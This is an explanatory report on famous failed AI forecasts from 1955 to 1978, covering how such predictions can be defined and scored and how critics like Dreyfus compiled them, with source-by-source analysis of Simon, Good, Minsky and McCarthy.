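# Famous failed predictions of artificial intelligence: how they were collected, what they show, and whether forecasts have improved

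## What an AI forecast claims and how it can be judged

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines to do things that people use intelligence to do, such as proving theorems, translating or playing chess. Almost from the start, some of its leading researchers predicted that machines would equal human beings within a few decades. Several of their dates passed long ago, and critics often cite the failures as a reason to discount newer predictions. Muehlhauser (2016), who studied the old forecasts for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, asked whether people today should correct their own expectations for those earlier errors. The answer depends on what the early researchers claimed and how sure they were of it.

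### A short chronology

The field took its name from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy (1955) asked for ten people for two months. He thought a well-chosen group could make "a significant advance" in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language or improve themselves. Muehlhauser places the peak of optimism between that workshop and 1973.

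In 1966 an American advisory committee found that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text or was about to, and the US government cancelled its translation projects. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report for the British government, which then ended support for AI research in all but two universities. Historians disagree about how deep the slump in AI research was. One of them, the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, calls the decade from 1975 "boomtimes". But the histories that Muehlhauser read agree that by the early to mid-1970s most researchers had begun to see how hard their original aim was.

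Funding returned in the early 1980s with expert systems, programs that apply a human specialist's rules to one narrow task. The first commercial success, R1, configured orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving it an estimated $40 million a year. Older researchers feared a second disappointment, and at a 1984 panel they introduced the phrase "AI winter" to warn their colleagues. From about 2012 deep learning took over, in which engineers train large networks of simple numerical units on examples instead of writing the rules by hand. It produced the language models behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in 2022. The systems of 2026 write working software and prove new theorems. People still dispute whether any of them has reached human level, and part of the dispute is about what "human level" means.

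### What the forecast is about

In this report, human-level AI means a machine that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work a person can. A timeline forecast gives a date or period for its arrival. A milestone forecast says when a machine will do one named thing, such as beat the world chess champion. Early researchers did not always separate the two. According to a 1983 history that Muehlhauser quotes, many of them believed that discovering the essence of great chess would mean discovering the core of human thought. For them, a forecast for chess was nearly a forecast for human-level AI. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, and human-level AI did not follow. A milestone forecast can therefore come true or fail without settling when human-level AI will arrive.

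Timeline forecasts also differ in which event they predict. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 and gave different groups different definitions. "High-level machine intelligence" meant that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" applied the same standard to every occupation. Occupations consist largely of tasks, so machines that met the first definition should also meet the second, or come close. Yet the combined answers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116.

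Grace and colleagues do not know why. They point out that the occupation group had first thought about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and that only the other group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Answers also depended on the form of the question. Respondents who named a year for a given probability put the 50% point for high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who named a probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

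Other surveys asked about less capable machines. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) surveyed machine-learning researchers about machines that can do "every or almost every task" that humans can do now. The questionnaire in GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* required only that machines do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person. Because these definitions differ, dates from the surveys can't be compared directly.

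A forecast can also be ambiguous about whether something will be technically possible or in general use. Gordon and Helmer distinguished the two in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), written for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They asked one panel about the "feasibility (not necessarily acceptance)" of correcting hereditary defects, but about the "widespread" use of drugs that alter personality. Their population panel agreed much more closely on when simple birth control would be available than on how far people would accept it. Grace and colleagues told their respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". For single tasks, they defined this as one of the best-resourced laboratories being able to do it in less than a year if it chose to, so a forecast could be right even if nearly everybody still did the work by hand.

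### Dates, deadlines and judges

A forecast's horizon is the number of years between when it was made and the date it names, so a prediction made in 1967 for 1990 has a horizon of 23 years. A forecast is resolved once its outcome can be settled, either because the event has happened or because the date has passed.

A forecast that names a year can be read in more than one way. "By 1990" sets a deadline, which an event in 1975 would meet. "In about 1990" estimates when the event will happen, so an event in 1975 would refute it. "In 1990 there will be such machines" describes the state of the world in that year, regardless of when the machines first appeared. The same event can therefore make a forecast right under one reading and wrong under another. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* describes a study that treated every old forecast as an estimate of when something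 would first occur. One forecast, made in 1975, described the antennas that deep-space stations on Earth would have in 1985. The assessors marked it wrong by 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972.

A forecast must also be precise enough for someone to decide whether the event took place. One of the RAND forecasts was of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" in the year 2000. Open Philanthropy asks whether a machine would count if it did well on IQ tests but could do nothing else. Gordon and Helmer noticed this problem during their study and replaced a loosely worded item on machine intelligence with one about a machine that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150. They later added that "comprehend" meant only the ability to answer questions printed in English. The middle half of the answers ranged from 1985 to 2025 before that clarification and from 1984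 to 2000 in the round after it.

The clearer wording may not fully explain why the experts' answers moved closer together, since the panel normally saw a summary of its earlier answers between rounds. Gordon and Helmer did not claim that clearer wording generally had this effect. The reworded question was easier to settle, but it was also further from human-level AI.

Another option is to leave the wording loose and appoint judges. On the forecasting site Metaculus, one question asked whether two groups of inventors would produce "fairly convincing evidence" of a new kind of nuclear reaction by the end of 2018. Two named people would settle the question, and three physicists would vote if those two disagreed. Forecasters knew how the question would be settled, but they had to predict the judges' opinions as well as the physics.

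Early AI forecasts had no precise terms and no appointed judges. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, wrote that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". A generation could mean twenty years or thirty, which puts the deadline at 1987 or 1997, and it is unclear how much of the problem could remain if it were "substantially solved". Minsky added that he was convinced, but that could mean he was 70% sure or 99% sure. A forecast such as "there is a 50% chance of human-level AI by 1990", with an agreed definition, can be scored, because on 1 January 1991 anyone can record whether it happened and compare the result with the 50%. Minsky's forecast cannot be scored this way because it gives no probability, though it may still be false if every reasonable reading of it is false.

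Words are a poor substitute for a numerical probability. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the plan had a "fair chance". The man who wrote the phrase later said he had meant odds of 3 to 1 against. In a poll by the forecasting company Good Judgment, reproduced in *Vague verbiage in forecasting*, participants interpreted a "fair chance" as anything from 15% to 75%, with a median of 60%.

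### Scoring a probability

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 30% chance, about three in ten of them happen. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, checked 85 rain forecasts this way at the US Weather Bureau. When the forecaster gave rain at least an 80% chance, it rained only about half the time.

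The measure that now bears Brier's name puts a number on each forecast. For a yes-or-no question, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and square the result. The Brier score is the average of these squares over all the questions, and lower is better. (Brier himself added up the squares for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are exactly double the ones used here.)

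Suppose two people forecast whether a program will win a translation contest this year. The first says 10%, the second says 50%, and the program wins. The first scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and the second scores (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25. If the program had lost, the first would have scored 0.01 and the second would still have scored 0.25.

| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
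|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |

Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 30% chance. If she states the probability *p*, she expects a score of 0.3 × (1 − *p*)² + 0.7 × *p*², where lower is better. That comes to 0.25 if she says 10% or 50%, and 0.21, the lowest possible value, if she says 30%. Statisticians call a score with this property "proper". Kolassa explains in *The Brier score and its decomposition* that the property disappears without the square. If the score were the plain distance between forecast and outcome, she would expect 0.3 + 0.4*p* and would do best to announce 0%.

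A score means little without something to compare it with. In Brier's example it rained on 3 occasions out of 10, so a person who knew only that frequency could have said 30% every time and scored 0.21. The forecaster did better, scoring about 0.10. Weather services can calculate such a baseline from long records, but there are no past arrivals of human-level AI to calculate one from. Open Philanthropy found that the comparison is seldom possible for old long-range forecasts of any kind. Without a baseline, a forecaster who picks easy questions can look better than one who attempts hard ones.

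### Early, overconfident or vague

People who call an AI forecast a failure may mean different things. Imagine three researchers writing in 1960. Adams gives human-level AI an even chance of arriving by 1980 and a one-in-four chance of not arriving before 2100. Baker is 95% sure it will arrive by 1980. Clark writes that thinking machines will come in the foreseeable future.

By 1980, the predicted AI has not arrived. Adams's central date looks too early, but he allowed for a long delay, so he scores 0.25. Baker named the same year but scores worse, at 0.90, because he left almost no room for being wrong. A list that records only dates would show the same mistake for both. The flaw in Clark's forecast is that nobody can show it to be wrong. Real forecasts can be almost as hard to refute, even when they include figures. In 1977 McCarthy thought that AI would take "five to 500 years", which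 nobody can refute before 2477.

Suppose that a fourth researcher, Davis, had given human-level AI a 30% chance of arriving by 1980. It did not arrive, as she expected, but even if it had, that alone would not have shown her to be wrong. Wharton's *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts* criticises a journalist for making this error when he called a forecast "wrong" because it had given a law a 25% chance of surviving and the law survived.

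The missed date reveals little about Davis. Suppose an observer thinks her 30% forecasts are equally likely to be sound or to describe events that happen only 10% of the time. A miss has a probability of 70% in the first case and 90% in the second, so one miss should raise the observer's probability that her forecasts are unsound from 50% to about 56%. A miss is much stronger evidence against Baker. Its probability is 5% if his 95% forecasts are sound and 50% if such events happen only half the time, so one miss should raise the observer's probability that his forecasts are unsound from 50% to about 91%.

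Missed forecasts add up as evidence against early forecasters only when they concern separate events, such as rain on ten different days. Fifty predictions that human-level AI would arrive by 2000 all concern the same event, so its absence is a single outcome however many people predicted it. That outcome counts heavily against forecasters who were nearly certain and only slightly against those who were less certain.

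Most of the early predictions don't include a number that would show which group their authors belonged to. The computer scientists surveyed in 1972, in the earliest survey on human-level AI that Muehlhauser found, do not seem to have been asked for one either. Readers can judge how sure the founders were only from their wording and the surrounding pages.

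## The best-known forecasts from 1957 to 1978, read in their sources

Some of the founders' forecasts are better documented than others. Herbert Simon, I. J. Good and Minsky published most of theirs under their own names, but the one with the shortest deadline comes from a magazine article whose quotations Minsky denied. Muehlhauser tracked down the originals of many early forecasts, and the context sometimes changes what a famous sentence means. The Dartmouth proposal, the oldest document that critics hold against the field, gives no date for human-level AI.

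### The Dartmouth proposal, 1955

McCarthy wrote the proposal with Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. They started from the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence so precisely that a machine can simulate it. They wanted to find out how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. But they expected only a significant advance on "one or more of these problems" by the end of the summer of 1956.

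Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, class the proposal as a plan, meaning a prediction that a scheme will succeed if carried out. They do not find the full text excessively optimistic. The organisers knew that a machine cannot search through every possibility and that everyday language differs from formal language. Several had a long record of turning hard problems into simple models that worked, and the reviewers suggest that the organisers expected the same to happen here. The reviewers still conclude that the predictions were "very wrong", because every task on the list turned out much harder than the organisers had claimed and nobody had completed any of them by 2014.

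That verdict fits the list of aims better than it fits the forecast. A significant advance on one problem does not require solving it, and the organisers did not say how large the advance had to be. Better evidence of failure is McCarthy's remark at a 2006 conference that the workshop had not lived up to his expectations because "AI is harder than we thought". He had evidently hoped for more than he wrote in the proposal, but we cannot check those unstated hopes.

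### Simon and Newell's four predictions, 1957

On 14 November 1957 Simon gave the banquet address at a meeting of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. Operations research applies mathematics to practical decisions, such as how to schedule a factory. Simon had prepared the talk with Allen Newell, and they published it early the next year as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958).

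Conversable Economist's blog post *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes the talk at length and shows how the predictions fitted into a larger argument. Simon told his audience that their methods worked only on well-structured problems, which people can state in numbers and solve by a known procedure. Most of an executive's decisions are different, because the goal may be vague, the important facts may be in words, or no workable procedure may exist. People handle such problems with heuristics, which are rules of thumb that guide a search without guaranteeing an answer. Simon and Newell believed they now knew how to program a computer to do the same.

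Their main evidence was a program, written with J. C. Shaw, that searched for proofs of mathematical theorems. Other researchers' programs could tell the letter O from A, design small electric motors or play "a pretty fair game of checkers". Several could play chess at a basic level. Simon called his assertions very strong and warned that successful examples were "still very few". He then made four predictions for the next ten years.

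In an equally famous sentence from the talk, Simon said that machines already existed that "think, that learn, and that create", and that in "a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind has. This is the closest the talk comes to a timeline for such general AI, but it gives no date, and the ten-year deadline applies only to the four milestones. Muehlhauser finds the sentence's meaning unclear, though he thinks it sounds as if Simon expected very general AI within a few decades.

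**Chess.** Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a computer "will be the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition". Counted from the talk, the deadline was November 1967. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, so the prediction came true 30 years late. (An online catalogue, Boys Who Cried AI's *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell*, counts from the printed version and puts the deadline in 1968.) Gobet, in the obituary *Herbert A. Simon (1916–2001)*, reports that Simon considered 30 years instead of ten a rather small error, but the full wait was 40 years, of which 30 were the delay.

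Sullivan (1997), in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, pointed out a few months after the match that it was not for the official title. Read literally, the prediction did not come true even in 1997. But the clause about the rules suggests that Simon and Newell cared about who could play best, not who held the title, and Kasparov was widely recognised as the best human player.

Deep Blue's win did little to confirm the argument Simon had made in 1957. Simon and Newell expected a champion program to use heuristics to examine a few promising moves, much as a person does, but Deep Blue relied mainly on brute force, working through enormous numbers of positions. According to Gobet, Simon was pleased by the result and disappointed by how IBM had achieved it.

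Another forecast was that a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". Whether and when this came true depends on how much of the work the computer has to do. In 1976 two mathematicians used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any flat map without giving neighbouring countries the same colour (the four-colour theorem). The theorem was important, but people had conjectured it in the nineteenth century. The mathematicians devised the proof and used the computer to check a very large number of cases.

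In 1996 a program at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States solved the Robbins problem, an algebra question that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than sixty years. This time the program found the proof, although Herbert Robbins had posed the question in the 1930s. Sullivan offers it as the closest match he can think of. The prediction came true nine years late if the four-colour theorem counts, and 29 years late if only the Robbins proof does. If the machine must also think of the theorem, the prediction had still not come true by 1996.

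Simon's wording gives some support to counting the Robbins proof. Earlier in the talk he said his theorem program could "discover proofs", which he distinguished from checking them. But in the prediction itself, the computer is to discover the theorem, which strictly means finding the statement as well as the proof.

**Music.** Simon predicted that by 1967 a computer would "write music that will be accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value". He had just told his audience that the ILLIAC, a computer at the University of Illinois, already composed music. "A competent judge" had told him that the result was "aesthetically interesting". If one judge's approval were enough, the prediction would already have been close to true.

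He asked for more than that, but he did not specify whether one critic was enough or most had to agree, whether the critics could know that a machine wrote the piece, or whether a person could pick the best of a hundred attempts. Each choice gives a different date for success. Thirty years after the deadline, Sullivan could not name a matching case and asked the readers of his mailing list for even a partial one.

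Simon's last prediction was that most theories in psychology would be computer programs or "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs". The version in Conversable Economist stops after "qualitative statements". Most psychological theories already consisted of qualitative statements, so the shortened prediction was true when Simon made it.

Simon's forecast, in its full wording, almost certainly failed. "Most theories" requires a majority, and in 1997 Sullivan could say only that computer models of thought had become influential. Gigerenzer and Goldstein, two psychologists who corresponded with Simon about the history of the idea, write that his colleagues at first resisted the view of thinking as computation and accepted it late. The acceptance did not last as he had hoped. Gobet writes that in Simon's last years, networks of simple connected units and then the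 study of the brain were overtaking his kind of psychology.

So by November 1967 none of the four had clearly come true. The mathematician Richard Bellman had objected to the predictions years earlier in a letter to the journal. Simon and Newell's (1958) *Letter to the Editor---Reply* summarizes his view of them as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist". The chess prediction had especially little support. A colleague of Simon's, quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, recalls that the program had never played in a tournament and showed serious weaknesses even against unremarkable players.

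The same colleague says that Simon later defended such predictions because they "galvanized the field" towards important goals. This makes it harder to know what the ten years meant, because a researcher who wants to encourage others may name a date he thinks possible rather than the one he thinks most likely. But Simon also defended the four predictions as forecasts. In a 1998 email exchange, Rapaport and Simon (1998), he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology". He said that in the same position he would make them again for the same reasons, and added in brackets that some people never seem to learn.

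### Simon's "within twenty years", 1960

In 1960 Simon wrote a sentence that people quote even more often, saying that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". In the full passage, which Muehlhauser quotes, Simon does not forecast that machines would replace human workers by 1980, though the sentence alone seems to.

The passage is about how people and machines will divide work. The famous sentence begins "Technologically". In the next, which begins "Economically", Simon lists the work in which people will keep their greatest comparative advantage. He names jobs that involve handling rough, irregular surroundings, including some manual work and driving earth-moving equipment. He adds some kinds of problem solving that no one has reduced to a procedure, and services in which people need to meet face to face.

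In economics, having a comparative advantage in a task means giving up less other work to do it, which is different from being better at it. Suppose a machine can check 100 invoices or serve 4 customers in an hour, and a clerk can check 10 invoices or serve 2 customers. The machine is better at both jobs, but in the time it takes to serve one customer it could check 25 invoices, while the clerk could check only 5. As long as the firm has a limited number of machines, it does best to use them for invoices and leave the customers to the clerk.

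Muehlhauser concludes from the passage that Simon may not have been talking about human-level AI. That goes a little further than the economics requires, because people can keep a comparative advantage even over machines that outperform them at everything. Simon could therefore consistently expect machines to have full human ability and people to have plenty of jobs. The context rules out the popular reading, in which he forecast the end of human work, but it barely weakens his technical claim. That claim was wrong, because in 1980 there was a great deal of work that no machine could do. He also expected people to be "somewhat less" involved in an organisation's daily work and somewhat more in maintaining the system that did it, which is too vague to score.

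Later accounts often date the sentence differently. Boys Who Cried AI's *Herbert A. Simon* cites Simon's 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, which makes his deadline 1985. Swarthmore College's *The Logic Theorist and its children* moves the prediction to the late 1960s but keeps the 1985 deadline, which is less than twenty years later.

### I. J. Good's four dates, 1959 to 1970

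The British mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good gave a date for advanced AI at least four times in eleven years, and he was unusually open about his uncertainty.

In a 1959 report he guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989 around a central guess of 1979. The guess was conditional on somebody building such a machine within a hundred years, which he thought "odds on", or more likely than not.

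The condition makes the forecast much weaker than the date alone suggests. Suppose Good meant 60% by "odds on", and was 80% sure of his range if the machine came within the century. Then he gave only a 48% chance (0.6 × 0.8) that it would arrive between 1972 and 1989. The two percentages are invented, but any reasonable choice leaves a large chance that the machine would not arrive in those years.

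The phrase "really useful" also sets a low standard. By 1986, within Good's range of dates, the expert system R1 was saving its owner millions of dollars a year, and nobody would call it an artificial brain. But Good's next sentences show that he meant something greater. He wrote that once a machine was good enough, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, people could use it to design a better one. An "explosion" would follow, machines would take over all the problems of science, and nobody would need to work.

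In 1962 Good explained how this might come about. He argued that a baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, and that only about a million of those years produced anything in human form. He concluded that the earlier stages must be the hard part, and thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Getting from there to a baby would mostly take more money, and a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more. People could then teach the machine how it worked and ask it to design a larger and cheaper successor.

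His guess for "when all this will come to pass" was 1978, with no margin of error. He estimated the cost at 10 to the power 8.7 ± 1.0 dollars, or about $500 million, with a range of $50 million to $5 billion. As far as anyone could tell, 1978 passed without even the lizard, and there was certainly no explosion in science.

In 1965 Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man", and he thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build one in the twentieth century. This is the easiest of his forecasts to score, because the deadline is clear and the definition is so demanding that nobody could claim such a machine existed by the end of 2000. If "more probable than not" meant 60%, his Brier score is 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 he would have received for saying 50% but far better than the 0.81 for saying 90%.

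In 1970 he expected the ultraintelligent machine "c. 1994 ± 10", or between 1984 and 2004. His central date in 1962 had been 1978, 16 years earlier. The two forecasts describe slightly different events, but in both, machines overtake the best human scientists.

### Minsky in 1961 and 1967

In 1961 Minsky said that "within our lifetime" machines "may surpass us in general intelligence", and he believed that Simon and his colleagues shared this view. He was 33 at the time and lived until 2016. His statement shows that he took the possibility seriously, but because he said only that it "may" happen, no outcome could prove it wrong.

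In a panel discussion the same year, Minsky said that an IBM 704 with a larger memory might be as intelligent as a human being "in fairly broad areas", though he doubted it. The 704 was a 1950s computer, and Muehlhauser cites an estimate that a 2015 smartphone was 2.9 million times as fast. Minsky was more willing to bet that a properly programmed 704 could read printed letters faster than a person. His bets, as quoted, had no dates. John Pierce of Bell Labs, who was not persuaded, replied that they were nice bets but asked how long he would have to wait.

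The forecast in his 1967 book did have a deadline of one generation, which means between 1987 and 1997 depending on how long a generation lasts. By then, he wrote, the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" and "few compartments of intellect" would be beyond the reach of machines. He had just listed the "beginnings" that gave him confidence: machines that played games and learned to play them, did mathematics with symbols instead of numbers, and dealt with expressions in ordinary language.

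The words "few" and "substantially" allow for some exceptions, but not for as many as there were. At the start of the period, the successful programs were still narrow expert systems. Minsky argued, according to a 1984 article in *Fortune* magazine, that these systems mostly used twenty-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical. At the end of the period, ten years after its start, a machine could beat the world chess champion, but most compartments of intellect were still closed to it. The forecast failed on any fair reading, and unlike the 1961 statement, it was one Minsky said he was convinced of.

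### The disputed *Life* article, 1970

The most extravagant prediction attributed to Minsky has a much poorer source. It comes from *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), an article in the American magazine *Life* about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach reports that Minsky told him "with quiet certitude" that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being". It would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. It would then educate itself, reach "genius level" in a few months, and have incalculable powers a few months later.

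Counting from 1970, the forecast meant a human-level machine between 1973 and 1978. Darrach says he checked it with other researchers, who found it somewhat wishful. A common reply was "Give us 15 years", which would have meant 1985, but he does not name the people who said this. He writes that all the researchers agreed such a machine would come.

Minsky denied having made the prediction. The historian Daniel Crevier reports that Minsky denied it vehemently as soon as he saw it in print and put out a letter denouncing the article. Another historian, Pamela McCorduck, says he wrote a long rebuttal of the quotations. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky said the quotation was "made up".

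Other researchers also complained. Bert Raphael, one of the leaders of the Shakey project, had spent a lot of time with Darrach. He told McCorduck that many of the direct quotations in the article were "imaginary or completely out of context". He also disputed the opening scene, in which Darrach describes following the robot down a corridor at about four miles an hour as it looked through each open door. In the fourth room, Darrach wrote, it found a platform with a block on it, pushed a ramp into place, rolled up and nudged the block off. Raphael said that his group was switching computer systems throughout the visit and never demonstrated anything to Darrach.

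Readers can check some of the article's faults without relying on Raphael. Darrach spells the robot's name "Shaky" throughout and calls Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid the foundations of computer science, "Ronald Turing". He writes that with the right equipment and some basic instructions, the robot could travel about the moon for months without direction from Earth, gathering rocks and bridging crevices with planks. Crevier judges that it could barely get along a straight corridor.

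Some of these errors count more than others against the quotation. The wrong first name shows carelessness, but a careless reporter can still copy down a sentence correctly. The claim about the moon shows a tendency to exaggerate, which is more worrying in someone reporting a dramatic forecast. Raphael's account of the demonstration, if accurate, is the most damaging, because a writer who invents a scene may also invent a remark. But Raphael was not a neutral witness, since he was speaking for a group that felt the article had embarrassed it.

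The article also contains details that fit badly with the forecast. Darrach says that Shakey understood about 100 words of written English and that no existing program could handle a large vocabulary. He reports that Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert had begun a two-year effort that autumn to teach a computer to understand nursery rhymes. Papert told Darrach that it took a page of instructions to tell the machine that when Mary had a little lamb she did not have it for lunch. Minsky might still have expected a machine to read Shakespeare by 1978, but this work would have given him reasons to doubt it.

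All this makes the quotation unreliable as a record of Minsky's words, but it does not establish what he believed. In the 1997 interview he said that around 1970 he had believed in "realism", and summed this up with McCarthy's remark that an intelligent system would take "from four to four hundred years". He was recalling his opinions from 27 years earlier, after the optimistic forecasts had failed, and Armstrong and colleagues warn that people unconsciously edit their memories until they seem to have been right all along. The earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing McCarthy's remark is from 1981.

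The closest signed evidence is Minsky's 1967 book, which agrees with neither version. In it he was "convinced" that the problem would be substantially solved within a generation. That is far sooner than four centuries, but he was not promising a human-level machine in three to eight years. By 1970 he may have become bolder or more cautious, or Darrach may have made a loose remark from conversation sound more definite. The rebuttal letter Minsky wrote at the time might help to decide, but Muehlhauser was still asking in 2016 whether anyone had a copy.

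Later collectors have often left out the dispute. For example, *Marvin Minsky*, from Boys Who Cried AI, attributes the forecast to Minsky with a deadline of 1978 and does not mention that he denied it.

### McCarthy's "five to 500 years", 1977

The remark Minsky borrowed shows how differently a founder of the field could talk by the late 1970s. A 1977 article quotes McCarthy as saying that further progress needed "conceptual breakthroughs". He said this would require "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project" (the American programme that built the atomic bomb), with the Einsteins coming first. He believed it would take "five to 500 years". A 1978 article applies the same range to domestic robots. By 1981 Minsky was quoting the figures as four and 400.

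McCarthy's joke makes the serious point that AI first needed ideas nobody yet had. Nobody can schedule those the way managers can schedule engineering, even an effort as enormous as the Manhattan Project. His range of 5 to 500 years runs from 1982 to 2477. Nothing in the quotation suggests he had a middle date in mind, though the geometric mean of his range is 50 years, which would be 2027.

Muehlhauser could not trace the remark further back than 1977, so it is poor evidence for the early years, though people sometimes cite it to show that the founders were never as optimistic as their critics say. The little that is known of McCarthy's earlier views suggests that he was optimistic then. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that when McCarthy set up his AI project at Stanford in 1963, he aimed to build "a fully intelligent machine in a decade", a goal Moravec thought plausible for the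 time. Moravec was writing 25 years later, and a goal is not quite a forecast. Muehlhauser nevertheless guesses, from this account and McCarthy's admission about the Dartmouth workshop, that in the early years McCarthy expected much the same as Simon and Minsky.

### Deadlines, outcomes and sources

The table counts each delay from the latest date that the forecast's wording allows. For forecasts of human-level AI or beyond, the delay is a minimum, because people still dispute whether such a machine exists. Those delays run to 2022, the year ChatGPT was released, because no earlier system has a serious claim to qualify. The last column rates how well the source establishes what the person said, not whether the forecast was sensible.

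| Statement | Deadline | Outcome | Delay | Reliability of the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth proposal, 1955: a significant advance on at least one problem | Summer 1956 | Depends on what counts as "significant" | Cannot be calculated | High: the organisers' own text |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: computer chess champion | 1967 | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997, though not for the title | 30 years | High: their own published talk |
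| Simon and Newell, 1957: important new theorem | 1967 | Four-colour theorem in 1976 or Robbins problem in 1996 | 9 or 29 years, or longer if the machine must think of the theorem | High: the same talk |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: music that critics value | 1967 | No agreed test | Cannot be calculated | High: the same talk |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: most psychological theories about programs | 1967 | Almost certainly missed | No date of fulfilment | High, but some copies cut the sentence short |
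| Simon, 1960: machines capable of any human work | 1980 | Missed | At least 42 years | High for the words, but later writers often misdate them |
| Good, 1959: useful artificial brain, if built within a century | About 1979 (range 1972 to 1989) | Missed | At least 33 years | High: his own report |
| Good, 1962: machine as able as Newton, then an explosion in science | 1978 | Missed | At least 44 years | High: his own text |
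| Good, 1965: ultraintelligent machine "more probable than not" | End of 2000 | Did not happen | At least 22 years | High: his own article |
| Good, 1970: ultraintelligent machine | 1984 to 2004 | Missed | At least 18 years | High: his own text |
| Minsky, 1961: machines "may" surpass people | "Within our lifetime" | Cannot fail as worded | None | High: his own words |
| Minsky, 1967: AI "substantially solved" | 1987 to 1997 | Missed | At least 25 years | High: his own book |
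| Attributed to Minsky, 1970: average human intelligence | 1973 to 1978 | Missed | At least 44 years | Low: Darrach's report, which Minsky denied |
| McCarthy, 1977: "five to 500 years" | 1982 to 2477 | Still open | None yet | Fair: a press quotation, with a similar one in 1978 |

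## How critics and historians built the standard list

The people who first collected AI forecasts wanted to show that researchers were promising too much. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who studied machine translation, was doing this by 1959. He quoted Edwin Reifler's August 1957 claim that a device able to read a whole page at a glance would exist in about two years. Bar-Hillel then gave the best estimate he knew of, which was five years for a reliable and versatile print reader, but that deadline was missed too.

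*Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) tells this story as part of a much longer attack on the field. Hubert Dreyfus was a philosopher whose brother Stuart worked with computers at RAND. According to Brey (2001), RAND hired Hubert through this connection to evaluate its AI programme, which Newell and Simon headed. He was therefore reviewing the work of the same men whose forecasts he quoted.

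Dreyfus began with Simon's 1957 talk. He quoted all four ten-year predictions and hoped that AI researchers would meet in November 1967 to compare them with the results. He left out Simon's warning that successful examples were "still very few".

Dreyfus also checked whether reported successes were real. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby had praised a geometry program for finding a proof that the greatest mathematicians of 2,000 years had missed. Dreyfus traced the proof, of an elementary theorem about triangles with two equal sides, to Pappus, who wrote in about AD 300. Herbert Gelernter, who created the program, wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years. Dreyfus called this the first AI prediction with a short enough deadline to have failed completely.

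### What Dreyfus argued

Dreyfus saw the same pattern in game playing, problem solving and translation. In each field, quick success on easy tasks was followed by large claims and then by unexpected difficulty. He thought programs ran into difficulty because they lacked three human abilities. People can keep much of a situation at the edge of their awareness, tell the essential features of a problem from the accidental ones, and leave a word or a situation ambiguous until the context settles it.

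Dreyfus argued that a chess player first notices that a rook looks weak and only then works through the possible moves one by one. He called this second activity "counting out" and argued that it was all a program could do. That was enough for simple games, but in chess the number of possible continuations grows too fast.

Everyday problems are worse, because nobody can list in advance the facts that might matter. A person betting on a horse looks at its age, its jockey and its past results. Occasionally the race depends on something else, such as the horse's allergy to goldenrod or a recent quarrel between jockey and owner. A program would never finish examining every such possibility, but if it ignored them all, it would sometimes miss the fact that decided the race.

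Dreyfus compared AI researchers to alchemists, who had extracted quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold. He expanded the report into the book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972).

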